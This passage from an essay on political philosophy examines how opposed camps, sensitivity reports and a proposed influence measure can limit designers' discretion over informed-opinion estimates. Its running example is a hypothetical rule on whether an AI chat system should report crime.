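Critics object that the organisers decide who counts as a camp. In the crime-reporting example, some people may want the system to report only planned violence, or to report only after a human has read the conversation. Others may want it to warn the user first. If neither camp likes these ideas, neither has a reason to explain them well, and a balanced briefing will present two sides of an argument that many people would have framed differently.

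Fishkin and Luskin's definition of deliberation partly answers this objection, because it requires attention to every view that a significant part of the population holds. But their briefing documents cover proposals prominent among political elites, which may not match the views held by the public. Participants can raise other ideas in their small groups and put them to the experts, but ideas that first come up during the event won't be in the briefing or the survey.

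The organisers also cite participants' ratings. In a question-and-answer document about a deliberative poll on climate change, the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment says that balanced groups vet the materials and that participants consistently rate the materials and the experts very highly. These ratings are good evidence that both sides received fair treatment but poor evidence about omissions, because participants who have never heard of a third option won't notice that it was left out.

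The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) makes a related criticism of the Shin-Kori process, arguing that it gave the panel too little time and gave too little weight to people who live near the plant. A national random sample makes the second problem almost unavoidable. Ulsan, where the reactors stand, has a little over 2% of South Korea's population, so a panel of 471 would include about 11 of its residents. The organisers could reply that equal chances of selection make the panel representative. That is a good reason not to give residents extra votes, but the committee could still have given them a chapter of the booklet.

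Whoever commissions the exercise usually also sets the question. In 2023, Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots from Fishkin's lab at Stanford, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Even if the briefing is balanced, a company in Meta's position can ask how its chatbots should behave rather than whether it should release them. No well-known assembly on AI policy seems to have let opposed camps write its materials as the Korean committee did.

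Organisers could reduce the problem by asking a random sample, in an open question, what the government should do before anyone drafts the briefing. Any answer that at least, say, 5% of people gave would get its own page and its own place in the final survey, and the organisers would find someone who believes in it to write the page. The 1983 Dutch debate came closest to this, since its hearings took place before the committee settled the text. The organisers would still have to decide which answers to count as the same, and a camp that feared a popular compromise could ask them to split it into several versions that each fell below 5%.

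## Whether the designer's discretion is removed or only moved

Suppose the minister in the crime-reporting example adopts all three remedies. Supporters and opponents write the knowledge test together, an analyst runs every specification they agreed on, and the government publishes the full range of results. Someone still had to choose the camps and the arbiter, and someone will choose which figure goes into the press release. A critic could say that the designer's discretion has only passed to other people, and a defender could reply that nobody can now present a single estimate as the only result. It is easier to judge between them if we separate four things that can happen to discretion.

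| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Evidence or an agreed rule now settles the choice | Everyone accepts that the sample must match the census, so nobody can choose its age mix |
| Reduced | Someone can still change the result, but by less | A camp may add two specifications to an average, but no more |
| Dispersed | Several people make the choices that one person used to make | One official picks the quiz and another picks the controls |
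| Made visible | Readers can see what the choice did, but the person who made it can do as much as before | A ministry publishes all eight estimates and acts on the one it likes |

A procedure can do more than one of these. Having each camp write half of a test disperses the choice of facts and also reduces what either camp can do with it. But discretion can be dispersed without being reduced, and it can be made visible without being dispersed or reduced. For example, US agencies published four values for the social cost of carbon but still usually based their headline totals on one of them. Visibility has some value even then, because a ministry that picks 56% from a table that also contains 45% has to expect questions about its choice.

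### An argument for removal and an argument for mere dispersal

The defender could argue as follows.

1. A designer's discretion matters only where a different choice would change the result.
2. The sensitivity report shows every such change.
3. Therefore, no hidden influence remains.

A report can only show differences between specifications that somebody ran. Nobody can run them all, because there is no end to the knowledge questions one could write or the ways to word a policy question. A defensible specification that was left out might give a different answer. For example, the supporters' own four estimates did not indicate the result of the opponents' test.

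A finite list can cover some choices completely. In a regression where more knowledge always raises support, a higher knowledge threshold always gives a higher estimate, so the estimates for the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds bracket all those in between. Facts and wordings have no such order, so an analyst can't test two extremes and infer the rest.

Even a complete report would support a weaker conclusion than the defender wants, because a designer who discloses all of their influence may still have as much of it as before.

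The critic's argument goes wrong in a different place.

1. Someone still picks the specifications, the camps, the arbiter and the headline figure.
2. Each of these picks can change the result.
3. Therefore, as much discretion remains as before.

Both premises are true of the procedures described so far. Letting the public choose the procedure wouldn't change that, because someone would still have to word the question and decide whether the public must be informed before answering it. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because showing that people can change the result doesn't show how much they can change it. When one child cuts a cake and another chooses the first slice, both affect who gets what, but the child who cuts can no longer take three-quarters of the cake.

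### How much one person can change

The measure below is a proposal, not an established standard. A person's influence is the largest change in the result that the person can cause while everyone else's choices stay the same:

influence = max |f(x, others) − f(x′, others)|

Here f is the final figure, x and x′ are any two choices open to the person, and "others" stands for everyone else's choices, which are the same both times. The eight invented estimates give these values.

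| Person | Choice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A lone designer | Any one of the eight specifications | 11 points |
| An official who picks only the test | A or B | 11 points |
| An official who picks only the controls | Party identity held fixed or left out | 2 points |
| An official who picks only the threshold | Full score or 80th percentile | 1 point |
| One of two camps that each pick a test, if the government averages all the results | A or B | 4 points |
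| Someone who may only add the two near-copies to the average | Add them or not | 0.6 points |

Splitting the lone designer's job between three officials achieves very little here, because the official who picks the test can still move the estimate from 56% to 45% when the other two leave party identity out and use a full score. The government needs to divide the choice of test itself. If one official picked the test and the government averaged the four estimates for it, that official could move the result by 8 points, whereas if each camp picked a test and the government averaged all the resulting estimates, either camp could move it by only 4.

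Adding more authors further reduces each one's influence. With ten authors whose estimates can fall anywhere in an 11-point range, each can move the average by at most 1.1 points. But five who work together can move it by 5.5 points, so allies should count as one person. This matters for any procedure that uses opposed camps, because the members of a camp are allies by design.

Small influences can still decide close cases. The two near-copies reverse the verdict with an influence of only 0.6 points. A government should therefore publish the largest influence next to the margin of victory and limit how many specifications anyone may add. Without a limit, the person with the near-copies could add enough of them to move the average almost to 47.5%, a change of nearly 3 points.

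These figures are minimums, because they only cover options that someone has tried. If the lone designer could write a third test that gave 40%, the true influence would be 16 points. The measure also ignores whether people can predict which way their choices will move the estimate. In the example, a higher threshold raises the estimate with test A and lowers it with test B, so an official who has to fix the threshold before anyone picks a test can still move the result, but doesn't know which way. Requiring early commitment protects less against someone who chooses facts, since each camp can usually guess which facts help it.

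### Reasonable objections and the demand for certainty

Even a small influence may be too much if the result will bind people who never accepted the procedure. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that rulers must be able to justify their authority in terms that nobody has a "qualified" reason to reject. Some reasons don't qualify, such as the complaint that an arrangement fails to make you king or gives too much power to the fairies, but a mistaken reason can still qualify.

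Estlund uses this standard against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He accepts that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, but argues that this doesn't justify giving educated people more votes when only some people are well educated, because they may share biases of race or class that cancel out the benefits of their education. Informed-opinion estimates face a similar objection. Even if no one could reasonably deny that a better informed public would choose better, people might reasonably deny that we can work out what it would choose from a particular quiz and regression.

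Estlund debated this with Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006). Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund replied that educated people might differ from others in further ways that nobody has yet thought to control for. He claimed only that a reasonable citizen could worry about this. He also described an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring authority from expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

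Caplan answers in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, for instance by imposing a tariff on consumers, and that they do it without knowing better. Estlund accepts in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can be legitimate. He means his question seriously and thinks it sometimes has a good answer.

Ahlstrom-Vij responds to the worry about unknown factors by arguing that if critics can name a factor the model leaves out, analysts should build a better model. If they can't, he argues, they are asking for certainty that nothing is missing, which no electoral system could provide. Ordinary elections can also misrepresent what people want because of low turnout, redrawn districts, technical faults or voter suppression. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan similarly replies that objections like Estlund's would be fatal to democracy as well.

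They are right that certainty is too much to ask, but the advice to build a better model assumes people will agree on which model is better. Critics can propose adding authoritarianism, for example, but Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think it belongs in his main model. A citizen who thinks it does belong there has a qualified objection to that model.

Running rival definitions helps with objections of this kind. If the government can show the citizen that the majority stays the same when authoritarianism is included, the citizen has much less to complain about. With tests A and B the majority changes, so either camp could reasonably reject a decision based only on the other's test. Landa and Pevnick discuss a broader version of this problem in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. The "disagreement objection", as they call it, is that reasonable people can agree on who is qualified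 to fly a plane but not on who is qualified to exercise political power.

### Unmeasured differences between informed and uninformed people

Some errors could affect every specification equally. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens draw an analogy to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they take them when their risk is already high. Similarly, people who acquire knowledge might vote worse than everyone else for other reasons, even if the knowledge improves their votes.

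Ingham and Wiens apply this to Brennan's simulated oracle. Among people with the same recorded age, income, race and so on, those who get perfect scores on a political quiz may be more ambitious or conscientious than the others, want to impress friends who value political knowledge, or enjoy collecting facts that confirm their prejudices. Any of these traits could also affect their politics directly. Ingham and Wiens are concerned with whether informed people vote "correctly", but the same traits can distort an estimate of what people would want if they were informed, even if there is no correct answer.

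In a hypothetical example, half of the people with a certain profile follow politics keenly, half don't, and knowledge has no effect on anyone's opinion. Among the keen followers, 80% get a full score and 60% support crime reporting. Among the rest, 20% get a full score and 45% support it. Support is then 52.5% overall but 57% among people with full scores, because most of those people are keen followers. The regression would estimate an information effect of 4.5 points when the true effect is zero.

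A second quiz would give the same wrong answer if the keen followers did equally well on it. Opposed camps could each write a quiz and get the same result. Nobody's influence would look large, because the error doesn't come from anyone's choice between the listed specifications.

Estlund says only that a reasonable person could have a worry of this kind. Ingham and Wiens endorse the objection, though they don't claim that informed voters choose worse than others. They conclude that we have no reason to expect informed voters to choose better, and so no reason to take epistocracy seriously as a practical proposal. "No reason" seems too strong for informed-opinion estimates, because Sturgis's comparison with a deliberative poll is some evidence that unmeasured traits don't always invalidate the regression. But that comparison doesn't show that the regression would be reliable for a new policy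 or a new quiz.

Ingham and Wiens accept that one design would avoid the problem, the "enfranchisement lottery" proposed by the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra. A random sample of citizens takes part in some training before each election, and only they may vote. If everyone in the sample takes part, the training is the only systematic difference between them and other citizens. Brennan describes a version in which they must also pass a test. The test brings the problem back, because people from some professions or backgrounds will pass more easily, and committed partisans may try harder.

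Random selection removes one kind of discretion, since no official picks the people who will stand in for the informed public. But someone still decides what to teach them. Ingham and Wiens point out that the organisers' biases may influence the briefing materials, so a government that used a lottery would still have good reason to let opposed camps write those materials.

### Political capture

Some critics expect governments to abuse any test of political knowledge. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, quotes the law professor Ilya Somin, who points out that a government would have to choose the questions, weight them, and set the score that makes someone "fully informed". It could skew each decision to favour its supporters. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem thinks it almost certain that officials would use such a system to stop ethnic minorities and other vulnerable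 people from voting.

Gibbons argues that capture would be harder than this suggests, even if one party controlled the exam and its rivals refused to cooperate. Opponents could go to court, as they have done in the United States over electoral districts drawn to favour a racial group. They could also work out which facts the exam would probably cover and teach them to their supporters.

He admits that both defences have limits. Courts may side with the government or refuse to get involved, as the US Supreme Court now does when a party draws districts for partisan advantage. Writing an exam that your supporters can already pass is also easier than teaching people the answers to an exam someone else wrote.

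Teaching people the answers would also distort an informed-opinion estimate. Suppose 1,000 people share a profile, 200 of them get full scores, and half of those 200 support crime reporting. A party then coaches 50 other supporters of reporting to full scores. Now 150 of the 250 people with full scores support it, so the estimate for the whole group rises from 50% to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind. The coached people give correct answers without having the wider knowledge those answers are supposed to indicate. If both parties coach, the estimate may mostly reflect which party has more money.

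Joint design gives better protection because it removes the sole control that Gibbons assumes. Instead of writing the test alone, a governing party would have to influence the choice of camps or arbiter, which is harder to do quietly if each camp can object to the names, as the two sides could in South Korea. The camps would also need to keep the final questions secret until the survey, or draw them at random from a public list too long to memorise.

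Gibbons adds that politicians can also abuse speech restrictions, immigration controls and redistributive taxes to stay in power, and few people think the risk of capture rules out all of these. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks any risk of capture is disqualifying, but it is less helpful to a government that already has those powers and is considering another. Gibbons acknowledges in a footnote that each new institution gives self-interested politicians one more thing to capture. The harm would be much smaller if the estimate only advised parliament, since a party that captured it would still have to win the vote.

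### Omissions that both camps share

Neither camp has a reason to question an assumption that both share. Supporters and opponents of crime reporting might argue about false alarms without asking how long companies should keep conversations, since both assume there will be a record to report. The measure of influence would not reveal this omission, because it only compares choices that somebody considered. In the happiness study, too, both sides had assumed the same threshold, and it was outsiders who questioned it.

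Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Two large parties could both want to leave out a fact that helps a third party, and an arbiter they both trust may not notice that it is missing.

A government can let outsiders submit their own questions and specifications, with reasons. This reopens the dispute over which ones to include, and a camp could use outsiders to submit near-copies. It is still worth doing, because a rule against near-copies can deal with redundant questions, and without submissions the survey may miss questions that people can't answer once it is over. The government should therefore ask for submissions before the survey.

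### Deferring to an estimate

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, objects to asking citizens to obey decisions that others make for them by a supposedly better process. She distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. You may know nothing about the issue, have no reason at all to trust the person you defer to, or have no reason to expect that person to decide as you would if you had the relevant information and thought it over. She calls the last *politically blind* deference, which she thinks is the kind incompatible with self-government. Citizens can accept decisions they know nothing about, such as how to set interest rates, as long as the goals behind them are their own.

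An informed-opinion estimate seems designed to meet this objection, because it estimates what you would want rather than what an expert thinks best. But you have to take the analyst's word that the estimate matches what you would want. Lafont also argues that you may "blindly obey decisions" but "cannot blindly make them your own," because accepting a view as your own involves working out which of your other beliefs have to change. If you learn that most people favour editing the genes of human embryos, you don't yet know whether to conclude that it is harmless or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the two conclusions commit you to different views on other issues.

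Ahlstrom-Vij would reply that your informed preferences are your real ones. His example is a person who backs a cut in immigration because of a false belief about its effect on the economy, and later learns the truth. The person will regret that choice in a way they wouldn't regret a stranger's. He thinks this shows that they acted against what they really preferred all along. But they regret the choice only after learning the truth. Someone who sees a model's estimate that they would have chosen differently has learned nothing about immigration, so they have no new reason for regret. The example seems a better argument for informing people than for replacing their answers.

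A sensitivity report can help if it shows which facts change the result. A voter who reads that support falls among people who understand false alarms can look into false alarms and decide whether they matter. Voters can then use the estimate to decide what is worth learning. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that there are many reasonable ways to use other people's judgments without deferring to them blindly, and this looks like one of them.

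It is unclear how many voters would follow up a published spread of estimates. Lafont would let *minipublics*, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, inform public debate but not make binding decisions. Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, point out that such groups have little effect on public debate in polarised societies with partisan media. A published spread would probably have little effect there too.

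An elected body can also do some of the checking on voters' behalf. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing any legislative chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the lottery chamber's proposals would face public scrutiny before becoming law. Parliament could likewise scrutinize an informed-opinion estimate in public before acting on it. This would make deference less blind, but it would also weaken the estimate's power to correct voters' mistakes, which was the reason for having it.

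### Whether dispersal is good in itself

Constitutions divide power between courts, parliaments and governments so that none of them holds all of it, even when one could act faster alone. One might want to divide discretion over an estimate for the same reason, even if this didn't make the estimate more accurate. Someone on the losing side may find it easier to accept that the opposing camp could move the estimate by 4 points if their own camp could move it as much. The South Korean camps had many grounds for complaint, but neither could say the other had written the whole booklet.

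Dividing the design choices does little good when the people who share them want the same thing. Three officials from one ministry could split the choice of test, controls and threshold among themselves and still produce the figure their minister prefers. Dividing the choices between opponents can also make things worse if each side can veto the other's questions until only trivial ones remain.

Taking turns ruling isn't enough either. Landa and Pevnick imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. Different people would rule at different times, but everyone else would have the same complaint as before. Landa and Pevnick prefer elected representatives, whose rule they consider defensible. In a well-designed system, politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to become competent, and voters can replace those who remain incompetent.

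Voters can't replace an arbiter or the members of a camp in this way. If a dozen people share the choices behind an estimate, each can also blame the others for the result. Lafont has a related worry about minipublics, whose members represent only themselves and don't have to answer to other citizens. Sharing control is therefore a better way to design a test than to make the final decision. The camps and the arbiter can share control of the questions, but an elected minister should sign the decision on crime reporting and defend it at the next election.
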